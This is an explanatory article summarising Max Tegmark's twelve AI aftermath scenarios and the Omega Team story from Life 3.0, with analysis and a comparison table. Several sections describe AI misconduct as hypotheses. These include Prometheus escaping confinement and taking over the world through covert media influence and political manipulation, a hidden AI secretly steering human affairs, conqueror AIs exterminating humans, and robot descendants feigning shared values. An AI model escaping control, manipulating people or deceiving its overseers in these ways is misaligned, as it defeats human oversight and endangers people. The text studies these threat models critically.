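# The twelve AI aftermath scenarios in Max Tegmark's Life 3.0

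## The book, the Omega Team story and the questions behind the scenarios

The physicist Max Tegmark (2017) describes twelve AI aftermath scenarios in chapter 5 of *Life 3.0*, "Aftermath: The Next 10,000 Years". Each is a world that could result from the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as humans. A superintelligence, which he defines as general intelligence far beyond the human level, exists in eight of them: libertarian utopia, benevolent dictator, gatekeeper, protector god, enslaved god, conquerors, descendants and zookeeper. People have not built one in egalitarian utopia, 1984 or self-destruction, and in reversion they destroy the one they had.

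Tegmark, a Swedish-American professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worked for about 25 years on cosmology and quantum information before turning to machine learning and AI safety. In the spring of 2014 he founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from new technology, with his wife Meia Chita-Tegmark, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the Harvard graduate student Viktoriya Krakovna and the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn. In January 2015 the institute brought leading AI researchers to Puerto Rico to meet economists, legal scholars and technology executives. The meeting produced an open letter, later signed by more than eight thousand people, which called for AI research to aim for beneficial rather than undirected intelligence. Tegmark writes in chapter 1 that he left Puerto Rico convinced that the conversation should extend beyond AI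 researchers, and that he wrote the book to bring other people into it.

### The three stages of life

The title comes from a classification in chapter 1. Tegmark defines life broadly, as a process that can retain its complexity and replicate, so that the definition can cover machines as well as cells. He uses "hardware" for an organism's body and "software" for the algorithms and knowledge it uses to process what it senses and decide what to do.

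Life 1.0, the biological stage, evolves both its hardware and its software. A bacterium swims toward sugar by a rule fixed in its DNA, which changes only over many generations. Life 2.0, the cultural stage, still has an evolved body but designs much of its software by learning. Humans are the main example. Tegmark estimates that a person's synapses store roughly 100 terabytes of information and their DNA about one gigabyte, so most of what an adult knows cannot have been there at birth. Life 3.0, the technological stage, designs its hardware too. Tegmark says it does not yet exist on Earth, but reports that many AI researchers think it may arrive within the coming century. The boundaries between stages are fuzzy, and he suggests that mice might count as 1.1 and humans with pacemakers and artificial knees as 2.1.

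The main dispute in the book is over when Life 3.0 might come and whether it would be good for humans. Tegmark describes three camps. Digital utopians, among whom he counts the Google co-founder Larry Page, see digital life as the natural next step in cosmic evolution and expect it to turn out well if people leave it free. Techno-skeptics, such as the AI researcher Andrew Ng, think superhuman AGI is so far off that worrying about it now is a distraction. The beneficial-AI movement, Tegmark's own camp, holds that AGI could come this century and that a good outcome depends on safety work started well in advance. He thinks the danger comes from competence and requires no malice, just as people can flood a valley for a hydroelectric project without hating the ants that live there. A superintelligence will be very good at reaching its goals, so a great deal depends on whether those goals match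 ours. He calls a superintelligence whose goals match ours "friendly AI".

### The tale of the Omega Team

Tegmark (2017) opens the book with a short story about the Omega Team, a secretive group inside a technology company. The company's other staff see them as dreamers who are decades from their goal. Their AI, Prometheus, is worse than humans at many things, including social skills, but the Omegas have concentrated on making it good at programming AI systems. They accept the mathematician Irving Good's 1965 argument that, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, a machine that surpasses humans at all such activities could design a better machine, which could then design a better one again. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. The Omegas also believe that if they do not reach their goal first, someone less idealistic will.

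The Omega Team switches Prometheus on at nine on a Friday morning. It has no internet connection but can learn from a copy of much of the web. At first it is slightly worse than the team at programming AI, but it makes up for this with speed. By ten it has redesigned itself for the first time. At two in the afternoon, the fifth version far exceeds the team's benchmarks, and by nightfall the team puts the tenth to work earning money.

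The Omegas first earn money on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks such as transcribing audio for pay. Prometheus can do about half of the task categories acceptably. The Omegas run its task software on rented cloud computers, under invented names, and double their money every eight hours until the supply of tasks limits them to about a million dollars a day. Computer games would pay far more, but the team rejects them because it fears that Prometheus might escape through software running on customers' machines. Instead, it starts a media company, for which Prometheus makes animated films and series that the public believes come from independent studios around the world. The company takes in $10 million a day within a month of its site's launch and more than $100 million a day after three months.

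Prometheus next develops new technology. It writes research reports, which the Omegas pass to engineers they have hired in many places. Each engineer assumes that colleagues elsewhere did the work. Within two years the Omegas have better computer hardware than anyone else, and they keep it for Prometheus. Companies with no visible connection to the team sell other inventions, including better batteries, cheap solar panels, a cancer drug, and robots that gradually replace most workers in manufacturing, transport, farming and several other industries. These companies spend much of their profit on community projects and often hire people who lost their jobs to the robots.

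Within a year of the first launch, the Omegas have also opened free news channels without advertising, which they deliberately run at a loss. They first use the channels to build trust by funding serious local reporting and exposing real scandals, and in politically divided countries they give each faction its own channel. About two years in, they turn to persuasion. The coverage plays down old conflicts between nations and emphasizes the risk of nuclear war, and it is complemented by free online courses that Prometheus tailors to each learner. Support grows for an agenda of seven slogans: democracy, tax cuts, cuts in government social services, military spending cuts, free trade, open borders and socially responsible companies.

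Each slogan helps the Omegas. The five in the middle, from tax cuts to open borders, take power from states. Democracy gives a rich media empire more influence over who wins elections, and responsible companies take over services that governments used to provide. Parties that adopt the agenda win by landslides, with candidates Prometheus has picked. Tegmark explains their popularity by noting that the poorest half of humanity had earned only about 4 percent of the world's income, so the Omegas could win them over by sharing a modest part of their profits. A nongovernmental body, the Humanitarian Alliance, comes to coordinate the community projects. Its budget eventually far exceeds those of all governments combined, and it is effectively a world government. Carefully arranged coups and uprisings remove the few dictators who hold out.

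At this point a single power runs the planet for the first time, and the story ends with the question "but what specifically was their plan?" The reader knows in some detail how the Omegas took over but almost nothing about what they want to do with the world. In chapter 4, Tegmark says that he doesn't know their goal, asks what future the reader would create in their place, and points ahead to the range of options in chapter 5, which are the twelve scenarios.

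### Keeping control, losing it or giving it away

Chapter 4, "Intelligence Explosion?", continues the story along several branches. Tegmark asks readers to treat all of them with skepticism. He starts with the fastest and most dramatic ones because he thinks they are valuable to think through, whether or not they are the most likely. He argues that if we cannot convince ourselves they are extremely unlikely, we need to understand them well enough to take precautions.

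In one branch the Omegas keep control and their chief executive turns out to have the aims of a Hitler or a Stalin, or acquires them once he has power. Prometheus could then understand every call, message and camera feed on Earth, whereas present-day surveillance programs mostly aim just to record them. A compulsory "security bracelet" could track its wearer and punish disobedience automatically. Tegmark thinks such a state would be virtually impossible to overthrow from within, because an automated system would not refuse monstrous orders as human police sometimes do. Even if the chief executive has good intentions, government agents, or a foreign rival posing as them, might raid the company and take the technology.

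The Omegas might also lose control of Prometheus. Tegmark thinks it would probably try to escape, because it could pursue almost any goal faster without its keepers, and that it would very likely succeed. Its takeover would resemble the Omegas' own but go much faster, because Prometheus would not need to limit itself to technology the Omegas understood, as they had. Tegmark again leaves the final aim open, saying he does not know what Prometheus ultimately wants. In another variant, the team frees Prometheus on purpose, confident that its goals match theirs and will still match as it improves itself.

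### Slower routes and many powers

All of these branches assume a fast takeoff, in which machines go from below human level to far above it in days, and a unipolar outcome, in which one entity ends up controlling Earth. Researchers disagree about both. Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, Tegmark notes that a fast takeoff makes a unipolar outcome easier to reach, because rivals have no time to copy the leader's technology.

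The prelude depends heavily on that lead. The Omegas can double their money in hours because nobody else has anything like Prometheus. If takeoff took decades, other companies would sell similar AI labor, the price of online tasks would fall to almost nothing, and the Omegas would never earn the money that paid for their media empire. Power would more likely be spread among many players.

The speed of a takeoff depends on two quantities that Tegmark takes from Bostrom. Optimization power is roughly the amount of skilled effort going into making AI smarter, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of making further progress. Once the machine itself supplies most of the effort, effort grows with intelligence. If recalcitrance stays about constant, intelligence *I* then grows at a rate proportional to its level, d*I*/d*t* = *kI*, and doubles at regular intervals of (ln 2)/*k*. An intelligence explosion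 is growth of this kind, and it counts as a fast takeoff if the doubling time is hours or days.

Whether that happens depends partly on cost and hardware. An AGI that needed a million dollars of computing for each hour of human-level work would make headlines, but it would not start improving itself, since human programmers would be far cheaper. The explosion begins only when the machine's hourly cost drops well below their wages. It also matters whether progress needs new hardware, which may take months or years to build, or only new software. Prometheus had a large surplus of computing power, which Bostrom calls a hardware overhang, so it could double its capability many times by rewriting its code. The weekend in the story is therefore what one would expect with a monopoly, cheap computation and plenty of spare hardware, but it is a poor guide to a world that lacks any of them.

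Tegmark uses game theory to consider the longer run. Cells form bodies and people form states when cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no party gains by changing its strategy alone. Better transport and communication have tended to make such hierarchies larger, and he thinks a single world power would probably be stable with present technology. The speed of light makes tight central control harder. A message needs about 0.1 second to cross the Earth and return, which would feel like four months to a small AI performing a billion operations a second. He does not claim to know whether superintelligence would bring more authoritarian rule or more individual freedom.

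The chapter also covers cyborgs (humans whose bodies or brains have merged with machinery) and uploads (human minds transferred to a computer and run as software). Some thinkers expect the first AGI to be an upload. Tegmark agrees with the larger group who expect engineers to find a simpler route, just as aviation did not begin with mechanical birds.

### Scenarios that begin with the Omegas

Tegmark ties four of the twelve scenarios directly to the Omega story, and they differ in what the team does after it has won.

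| What happens after the takeover | Aftermath scenario |
|---|---|
| Prometheus never gets free and nobody releases it | Enslaved god |
| The Omegas learn how to make Prometheus want a flourishing human society, then cede control to it | Benevolent dictator |
| The Omegas cede control, and Prometheus later hides and erases people's knowledge of it | Protector god |
| The Omegas use Prometheus to abolish modern technology, and Prometheus itself goes last | Reversion |

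The same machine and the same conquest can therefore end in luxury under AI rule or in medieval farming. The prelude does not establish what the Omegas want or whether they can make Prometheus want it too, and the differences between the four outcomes depend mostly on these two unknowns. The remaining scenarios have less in common with the story. Tegmark compares one of the AIs in the conquerors scenario to Prometheus because it seizes the world in much the same way, but the Omegas did not build it. The libertarian utopia, with its many competing superintelligences, fits the slower, multipolar future of chapter 4 better than the prelude.

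### What we want before what will happen

Chapter 4 ends by asking what will actually happen, which Tegmark calls a trick question. It would make sense to ask this if a superior alien civilization arrived tomorrow, because we could do little about the outcome. But a superior AI civilization would exist only if humans built it, and they could shape the outcome while building it. He concludes that people should ask what ought to happen, since "if we don't know what we want, we're unlikely to get it." However, the influence he describes belongs to the AI's creators while they are creating it, and in several of his branches a dictator, a rival government or the machine soon takes the choice away from everyone else. This makes it more valuable to decide early what we want, but it doesn't show that the public would get what it chose.

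Chapter 5 accordingly opens with seven questions for the reader, here in shortened form:

1. Should there be superintelligence?
2. Should humans still exist, or should they become cyborgs or uploads, or give way to something else?
3. Should humans or machines be in control?
4. Should AIs be conscious, meaning that they have subjective experience?
5. Should the aim be to maximize positive experiences or to minimize suffering, or should this sort itself out?
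6. Should life spread into the cosmos?
7. Should civilization strive for a purpose we sympathize with, or is it enough that future beings seem content, even with goals we find banal?

These questions are about what readers want, rather than what they expect to happen. The answers constrain one another. For example, someone who wants both superintelligence and human control has chosen something close to the enslaved god scenario, and the fourth question then becomes a moral problem, because a conscious captive might suffer. Tegmark suggests writing down tentative answers before reading the scenarios and checking afterwards whether they have changed. He also invites readers to post and compare their views on a website.

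Tegmark says that the list is not exhaustive and that he chose it to span the spectrum of possibilities. At the end of the chapter he adds that many of the scenarios lack detail, but that he has tried to cover everything from high-tech to no-tech futures and all the central hopes and fears in the literature. He does not rank the twelve or assign them probabilities. When he tried them out on friends and colleagues, he found no consensus, and people who liked a scenario usually disliked something about it too.

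## The twelve scenarios and how each is supposed to work

At the end of chapter 5, Tegmark sorts the scenarios into three groups. Humans and superintelligence coexist in five of them, something prevents superintelligence in four, and humanity dies out in three.

### Humans and superintelligence coexist

In the libertarian utopia, many superintelligences share the Earth with humans, cyborgs and uploads, and the only law protects private property. The planet has three kinds of zone. Machine zones contain robot factories and computing centers but no biological life, and the competing superintelligences own most of these zones. In the mixed zones, computers, robots, humans and hybrids live together, many of them as software that can copy itself and move between machines. Human-only zones exist because groups of people agreed early on never to sell land there to non-humans. These zones ban enhanced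 people and machines with human-level intelligence or above. Life there is much like today's, but with little poverty and cures for most diseases. Tegmark credits the mixture of cyborgs and uploads to the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil.

The AIs are vastly richer than the humans but want to buy only land from them. This makes land in the mixed zones so expensive that most owners can sell a small part of theirs in exchange for a permanent basic income for themselves and their descendants.

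Tegmark doubts that this would last. The smartest AI might take over from the others. Machines that do all human work better and more cheaply wouldn't need humans, so it is unclear why they would respect human property. He quotes Kurzweil's answer that AIs will respect humans for creating them. Tegmark replies that we can't assume machines feel gratitude, and that even humans, who do feel it, use birth control to thwart the genes that made them. The AIs could also get the land legally, by persuading people to sell, for example to save a sick child's life, or by waiting while falling birthrates shrink the human population.

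Another objection is that a state that protects only property permits much suffering. Someone could legally make an uploaded copy of an enemy and torture it. Tegmark's example of human suffering comes from Marshall Brain's 2003 novel *Manna*, in which robots make most Americans unemployable, leaving them to live in robot-run welfare housing. A character explains that the robots keep them there because the wealthy don't want to see homeless people.

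In the benevolent dictator, protector god and zookeeper scenarios, one superintelligence holds all the power. Tegmark distinguishes them using psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which puts needs such as food and safety at the bottom and those such as meaning and purpose higher up. The zookeeper provides for the lowest levels, the benevolent dictator aims for education and fun, and the protector god prioritizes meaning and purpose.

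The benevolent dictator tries to work out what utopia would be for creatures with our evolved preferences, and then builds it. Everyone knows the AI is in charge, and it watches everyone and punishes disobedience. It aims for more than reported happiness, which it could maximize by putting everyone on a morphine drip. It divides the Earth into sectors for different tastes, including sectors for knowledge, art, parties, wildlife, gaming, traditional farming and particular religions. Universal rules forbid harming others, making weapons or trying to build a rival superintelligence, and each sector can add local rules. A person who breaks a local rule may choose between the punishment and permanent banishment from that sector, except in the prison sector. All children learn that they are free to move to another sector.

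Tegmark says that anyone who suffers in this world chooses to, but his own example makes that hard to accept. Two women who fall in love in a sector that bans homosexuality must either go to prison or leave their friends for good. He puts more emphasis on the lack of real challenge in an otherwise pleasant life. The AI has already made every discovery and will supply any improvement on request, so science and invention become pastimes. He compares this to a 1989 Julian Barnes story in which a man in heaven gets everything he wants for eons and finally asks to stop existing.

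The protector god avoids this by hiding. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), a summary for the Future of Life Institute, repeats the book's definition, in which the AI intervenes only in ways that preserve "our feeling of control of our own destiny". For example, it might have arranged for Hitler to die of a stroke. It might also prevent an accidental nuclear war in a way that looks like luck, or suggest useful inventions to people in their sleep. People then have problems to solve and can take credit for solving them, though the AI may have helped.

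The AI must let some preventable suffering happen, because constant rescues would reveal its existence. Tegmark compares this to the British codebreakers of the Second World War, who knew of submarine attacks in advance but acted on only some of the warnings. The scenario also raises the old religious question of why a good god allows suffering, and Tegmark's answer here is that people are happier overall if they believe they are free. Secrecy also limits technology, since humans can have only what they are able to reinvent and understand with a few hints.

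In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel described a system that Tegmark considers similar to the protector god, except that the protector god hides its existence. Goertzel's nanny would also be only mildly superhuman, perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would work to end disease and scarcity and would block technologies that threatened its mission. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, whereas nothing in the protector god scenario requires the AI ever to leave. Goertzel chose the word "nanny" because a nanny leaves once the children have grown up.

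The zookeeper AI keeps some humans alive because they are interesting to look at and keeping them takes very few resources, much as people keep pandas in zoos. It feeds them, keeps them safe and gives them enough stimulation to be worth watching. Tegmark points out that we design zoos to please visitors more than pandas, so we should expect human life there to be less fulfilling than it could be. He describes a second route to this outcome, in which designers give an AI the goal of keeping at least a billion humans safe and happy. The AI does this with virtual reality and recreational drugs in a large enclosure, and uses the rest of the Earth and the cosmos for other things. In his summary, Tegmark counts the zookeeper as "friendly AI" even though its humans lament their fate, which is a very loose use of the term.

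**Enslaved god.** People confine a superintelligence and use the technology it invents, hoping to end suffering without giving up control. Tegmark thinks some researchers aim for this by default when they work on "AI boxing", which means isolating an AI so it cannot escape. He quotes the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, who said in a 2015 interview that "machines are our slaves."

The result depends on the people in control, who could abolish disease and poverty or could treat everyone else as slaves and gladiators. If rival groups each had an enslaved AI, whoever believed theirs was stronger would be tempted to strike first, and the weaker side would be tempted to neglect containment in order to win. A single AI might still escape, and controllers who fear this can use only the technology they understand, as the Omegas did. They also need to become wiser as fast as the technology becomes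 more powerful. Their successors may not share their good intentions, so Tegmark says they would need a system of government that lasts for millennia and strikes a balance in four respects:

- **Centralization:** a single leader is efficient, but power corrupts and succession is risky.
- **Inner threats:** power may collect in the hands of a small group, or it may scatter into bureaucracy and factions.
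- **Outer threats:** if the leadership is too open, outsiders (including the AI) can change its values, and if it is too closed it cannot learn.
- **Goal stability:** goals that drift too much can turn a utopia into a dystopia, but goals that never change may not suit new technology.

No government has managed this. Tegmark's best example of a lasting organization is the Catholic Church, which has survived for two millennia and which critics accuse of changing both too much and too little. The scenario also faces a moral objection if the captive AI is conscious.

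### Something prevents superintelligence

The egalitarian utopia also comes from Brain's *Manna*, which contrasts the American welfare blocks with a new society in Australia. This society is the "fourth generation civilization", after hunting and gathering, farming and industry. Its founder argues that open-source software is free because nobody owns it, and that goods can be free too if robots make them from recycled materials and renewable energy. Every citizen receives 1,000 credits a week to spend on the robots' products. An outfit costs about six credits and housing costs between 100 and 500 a week, so many people don't spend their whole allowance. The credits exist to ration energy and materials fairly, and people have hardly any reason to want more of them.

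The novel's society is closer to equal common ownership than to the abolition of property that Tegmark describes. One of its nine core principles is that nothing is owned, but the founder pays for the project by selling a billion shares at $1,000 each, and the citizens are shareholders in the corporation that holds the land and resources. The society also has strict policing. It logs everyone's movements, and computers connected to people's brains through an implant called Vertebrane can disable the muscles of someone who seems about to commit a crime.

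According to Tegmark's summary, nobody builds superintelligence in this world because nobody has an incentive to. He is less sure in the scenario itself, where he says that *Manna* doesn't explain why there is no superintelligence. But in the novel, Brain argues that scientists work mainly for the joy of discovery and the respect of their peers, and his society gives them a large share of its resources. Removing the profit motive would not stop people like that from building a superintelligence.

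Tegmark therefore thinks the arrangement is probably unstable. Vertebrane keeps improving and might become superintelligent itself. About half the population, whom the novel calls Vites, live almost entirely in virtual reality while Vertebrane feeds and washes their bodies. They look forward to discarding those bodies and living as brains on racks, each taking up 2.5 liters. Uploading would be a natural next step, and an uploaded mind could then expand until it set off an intelligence explosion. Tegmark also objects that people treat the robots as slaves and seem to assume they aren't conscious. Yet one of Brain's characters says that Vertebrane and the robots act "consciously". She means that they evaluate what they learn and don't blindly run code, but a society that describes its robots this way has more reason to ask whether they have rights.

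**Gatekeeper.** A gatekeeper AI could make a society like this one permanent. Tegmark credits the idea to Anthony Aguirre. People build one superintelligence whose only goal is to prevent any other, while interfering as little as possible. It watches for attempts and starts with the mildest response, such as spreading the view that humans should run their own affairs. If researchers carry on, it discourages them, then distracts them, and finally sabotages their work, perhaps by using nanotechnology to erase the relevant memories from their brains. Robots slightly less intelligent than humans are still common.

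The main objection is that the gatekeeper blocks progress permanently. If settling the cosmos requires superintelligence, humans may never leave the Solar System. The gatekeeper would also step in only to stop humans from building a rival superintelligence, even if they were torturing one another or going extinct.

Like the gatekeeper, Goertzel's nanny blocks dangerous technology, but he wanted the block to be temporary. His later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a nanny that prevents dramatically superhuman AI forever. LessWrong's wiki entry *Nanny AI* reports an objection from the researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who suggest that making a nanny safe would require solving most or all of the problems of making a friendly AI. Goertzel thinks a nanny would be easier to build, because the hardest part of friendly AI is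 keeping an AI's goals fixed while it radically rewrites itself, and his nanny would be strongly inhibited from rewriting itself that way. This defense doesn't apply to the gatekeeper. Tegmark assumes that it keeps its goal throughout recursive self-improvement, so its builders would need to solve the problem Goertzel hoped to avoid.

**1984.** Humans, rather than a gatekeeper AI, prevent superintelligence in this scenario, which takes its name and form of government from George Orwell's novel. A global surveillance state bans advanced AI research and deletes the idea of superintelligence from the historical record. Citizens use the surveillance technology to keep one another in check, under rules that nobody has the power to change. The state has no leader to overthrow or replace, so it lasts for millennia.

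Tegmark argues that past totalitarian states collapsed partly because they lacked tools that now exist. He cites Wolfgang Schmidt, a former lieutenant colonel in the East German secret police, who recalled that his department could tap only forty phones at once and had to drop one person to add another. A modern state could do better without an AI like Prometheus, because machine learning far below the human level could pick out likely dissidents from recorded calls, emails and card payments. The main drawback of the scenario is stagnation. People give up everything that superintelligence could have brought them, and most don't mind because they have never heard of it. People who want a freer society survive only if they keep quiet.

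**Reversion.** This scenario is modeled on the Amish, but it removes modern technology by force and then destroys the machines that enforced the change. After the Omegas' victory, a propaganda campaign glorifies the farming life of 1,500 years ago. An engineered pandemic, which the planners blame on terrorists, reduces the population to about 100 million and kills everyone who knows any science or technology. Robots controlled by Prometheus then raze the cities, remove every factory, power line and paved road, and teach the survivors to farm, fish and hunt with early medieval tools. Once people have forgotten modern technology, the robots dismantle one another, and a thermonuclear explosion destroys the last of them along with Prometheus.

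About 7.5 billion people were alive when the book came out, so a pandemic on this scale would kill almost 99 percent of them. Oddly, the weakness Tegmark discusses is that the peace wouldn't last. The plan gives humanity a little over a thousand years, and he suggests that erasing all knowledge of agriculture could extend that. Eventually people would either redevelop technology or go extinct. A medieval society has no defense against a large asteroid, and in about a billion years the warming Sun will boil the oceans.

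### Humanity goes extinct

In the conquerors scenario, one or more AIs take control and kill everyone. Tegmark suggests they might see humans as a waste of resources, object to the damage we do to the planet, or worry that we will set off our hydrogen bombs by accident. He expects them to use a method we would not understand until it was too late. To show why, he imagines elephants 100,000 years ago discussing whether the newly evolved humans might wipe them out. The elephants don't threaten humans, who are small and weak, so they see neither a motive nor a means. They could not have guessed that people would carve tusks into status symbols or invent bullets. Humans have since driven eight of the eleven elephant species extinct. The analogy shows how a less intelligent species can fail to foresee a danger, but it provides little evidence of how likely an AI is to want us dead.

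Tegmark argues that intelligence does not guarantee worthwhile goals, in answer to people who think a more intelligent species would deserve to replace us. Computers that play losing chess, where the aim is to lose, are about as clever as those that play to win. Nick Bostrom made the same point in 2003 with a deliberately silly example, a superintelligence that only wants to make paper clips and kills humans for their atoms. Tegmark adds a story adapted from Moravec's book *Mind Children*, in which humans receive a computer program by radio from another civilization and run it. The program is a self-improving AI that covers the planets with factories and builds antennas the size of the Solar System. The last humans die believing that it must be doing something magnificent, but the antennas only rebroadcast the same message to its next victims.

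**Descendants.** This gentler extinction scenario also draws on *Mind Children*, where Moravec compares AIs to children who outgrow their aging parents. Every human is offered a lovable robot child that learns from them and adopts their values. A worldwide one-child policy slowly reduces the population, and people are treated so well that they think they are the luckiest generation in history. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the last, and 7.5 billion people would dwindle to a handful in about thirty generations, or somewhat less than a thousand years. Tegmark notes that the policy may not be necessary, because birthrates could fall far enough on their own.

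Tegmark's main worry is that the descendants and conquerors scenarios look almost the same over the billions of years that follow. They differ in how the last humans feel and what they believe will happen after they die. The robot children might only be pretending to share their parents' values, and might be waiting to make paper clips until their parents have died happy. Human affection is easy to manipulate, and nobody would be left to enforce any promise the AIs made.

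**Self-destruction.** Humanity can also die out without any successor. The slowest way is to do nothing, since natural disasters will eventually destroy a species that lacks the technology to prevent them. Tegmark spends most of this scenario on a faster way, accidental nuclear war, because it could happen even though almost nobody wants it. He points to many near misses, with causes such as computer faults, navigation errors and faulty intelligence. He uses 1 in 1,000 as a lower limit for the yearly risk and thinks the real figure is very probably higher.

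If the risk is the same every year and each year is independent of the others, the chance of getting through one year without a war is 0.999. The chance of getting through 10,000 years is 0.999 multiplied by itself 10,000 times, which is about 0.000045. The chance of at least one war is therefore

1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 99.995%.

At the same yearly risk, war becomes more likely than not after about 693 years. For the chance over 10,000 years to fall to one half, the yearly risk would have to fall to roughly 1 in 14,400. The calculation depends on Tegmark's condition that we keep behaving as we do now, and no country's behavior has stayed the same for anything like 10,000 years.

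The calculation also concerns war, not extinction. Tegmark says most scientists guess that even a war that killed 90 percent of humanity would not cause extinction. He is less confident, because the effects of nuclear weapons have surprised people before. The superpowers had deployed 63,000 hydrogen bombs before anyone realized that smoke from burning cities could block the sunlight. Later calculations found that in much of the main farming regions of the United States, Europe, Russia and China, summers would be about 20°C colder for the first two years after a war, and still about 10°C colder a decade later.

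Extinction becomes more likely if a country builds a weapon that can cause it. In 1960 the strategist Herman Kahn introduced the idea of a doomsday device, which would deter attack by automatically killing everyone on Earth in response. The physicist Leo Szilard had argued in 1950 that hydrogen bombs surrounded with cobalt could kill everyone. Radioactive cobalt has a half-life of about five years, which is long enough for it to settle over the whole planet and short enough for the radiation to be lethal. A designed virus that spread widely before causing symptoms might work too.

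Fairly unintelligent AI weapons could have the same effect. Tegmark imagines a superpower that builds billions of drones the size of bumblebees and programs them to kill anyone not wearing its radio identity tag. A rival builds its own swarm with a different tag. If war breaks out by accident, everyone dies, including remote tribes with no part in the conflict, because nobody wears both tags.

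## The comparison table and what its six properties separate

After his one-line summaries of the scenarios, Tegmark includes a second table, "Properties of AI Aftermath Scenarios", which compares the twelve worlds by six properties: whether superintelligence exists; whether humans exist, are in control, are safe, and are happy; and whether consciousness exists. The entries in the table below are inferred from his descriptions of the scenarios in chapter 5 and may differ from his own. "Partly" means that the answer varies between people or depends on what they do, and a dash means that no humans are left.

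| Scenario | Superintelligence exists | Humans exist | Humans in control | Humans safe | Humans happy | Consciousness exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Benevolent dictator | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Egalitarian utopia | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gatekeeper | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Protector god | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
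| Enslaved god | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Conquerors | Yes | No | – | – | – | Unclear |
| Descendants | Yes | No | – | – | – | Unclear |
| Zookeeper | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1984 | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Reversion | No | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Self-destruction | No | No | – | – | – | Unclear |

The text supports some of these entries better than others. Just before the conquerors scenario, Tegmark says that every world so far has at least some happy humans, which covers the first six rows. He says much less about how people feel in the 1984 scenario, and nothing about whether the farmers in the reversion scenario are happy.

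### Whether superintelligence and humans exist

Tegmark defines general intelligence as the ability to accomplish virtually any goal, including learning. The gatekeeper AI has this ability far beyond the human level, yet his summary lists its scenario among those where something prevents superintelligence. The two statements are compatible because the gatekeeper only prevents a second superintelligence. But the scenario offers little to people who oppose superintelligence because they think humans can't build one safely, since humans would have to build the gatekeeper safely.

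In the reversion scenario, superintelligence exists during the transition but not once Prometheus is gone. *The Prospects of the Mankind in the Era of Technological Singularity* (Smolin, 2020), a review of the book in a Russian philosophy journal, counts eight scenarios that presuppose superintelligence. This agrees with the table above, which counts the gatekeeper but not reversion. The table's "no" for reversion describes only the aftermath, so it leaves out the danger of the transition. The egalitarian utopia also gets a "no", but unlike reversion it doesn't require people to build a superintelligence and keep it obedient while it dismantles civilization.

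Humans exist in nine of the scenarios, although the zookeeper may keep little more than a minimal breeding population. Tegmark's discussion of extinction gives a reason to record survival as a simple yes or no anyway. He argues that, from a cosmic perspective, losing all of humanity would be much more than 10 percent worse than losing 90 percent of it, because extinction also rules out everyone who would have lived later, perhaps for billions of years and on billions of trillions of planets. On this view, a few survivors matter enormously if their descendants can recover. The farmers in reversion might recover, but the zookeeper's humans probably can't, so their survival matters less.

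It is also unclear who counts as human. Tegmark places uploads at the far end of the cyborg spectrum. In the libertarian utopia, software minds can copy themselves and merge, so even the size of the population keeps changing. If everyone uploaded, humans would be extinct as a biological species but would still exist if people are identified with their minds. In his opening questions, Tegmark treats survival, replacement, becoming cyborgs and uploading as different options, but a single column can't distinguish them.

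### Control, safety and happiness

Control could mean that people make everyday decisions or that they have the final say. In the protector god scenario, people make most everyday decisions but don't have the final say, because the AI can secretly change any outcome it dislikes. They can't find out whether they have the final say, since a world with a well-hidden protector god would look to them like a world without one. The gatekeeper's power to interfere is much narrower in practice, because its goal gives it a reason to overrule people on only one matter.

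Humans can be in control even when most people have no influence. In the enslaved god scenario, a single person might command the AI. In the 1984 scenario, people collectively maintain the system, but no person or group can change its direction. Whether humans control that system depends on whether control requires the ability to change it.

How safe a scenario is depends on the danger in question. The gatekeeper guards only against a rival superintelligence, and reversion removes the dangers of AI but not those of asteroids. The benevolent dictator cures disease and practically eliminates crime, which makes its world one of the safest on the list. But people there are safe only as long as they obey, because everyone wears a device that can sedate or execute them, and some offenses carry an instant death penalty.

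Happiness is also hard to judge in the benevolent dictator scenario. Tegmark first says that most people find their lives "highly fulfilling and meaningful", and later says that many have lives that feel pleasant but ultimately meaningless. Both can be true if people become less satisfied over time, and he does describe more and more of them moving to sectors where they can have almost any experience, then regretting that they always get what they want. Whether many of them count as happy depends on whether happiness requires a sense of purpose or only pleasure. Asking them might not give a reliable answer, because people who want more freedom keep quiet about it for fear of the AI.

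Whether humans are happy in the zookeeper scenario can depend on how it begins. In both Conn's summary and the book's, the humans lament their fate, which supports the "no" in the table. But in the version where the AI's designers told it to keep people safe and happy, the drugged inhabitants might report being very happy. The designers would have achieved their stated goal but produced a world that few readers would choose.

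### Consciousness and AI suffering

Chapter 5 does not make clear whether the last column concerns consciousness in general or only in humans. If it concerned only humans, it would repeat the column on whether humans exist, because living people have subjective experiences. The table above therefore uses the more plausible reading, consciousness in general.

Even so, the column is informative only for scenarios in which humanity is gone. In the nine scenarios with humans, the answer is automatically "yes", even if every machine in the world feels nothing. The column doesn't show whether the AIs are conscious, which is the subject of the chapter's opening question on consciousness. In *Superintelligence survey*, a public questionnaire that accompanied the book, Tegmark (2017) asks more directly whether people would want an AI helper to be conscious or a "zombie" that could at best pretend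 to be. Self-destruction gets an "unclear" because animals count too. A virus that killed only humans would leave other mammals alive, and Tegmark finds it easy to dismiss the claim that higher mammals can't suffer.

Smolin objects to Tegmark's definition of consciousness as subjective experience. He argues that the equation *x* = 5 kg is informative if we know what five kilograms is, but that the definition is more like *x* = *y* with both unknown. The definition identifies the subject, since people know from their own case what having an experience is like. But it provides no test for whether a machine is conscious, and the answers about consciousness in the conquerors and descendants scenarios depend on such a test.

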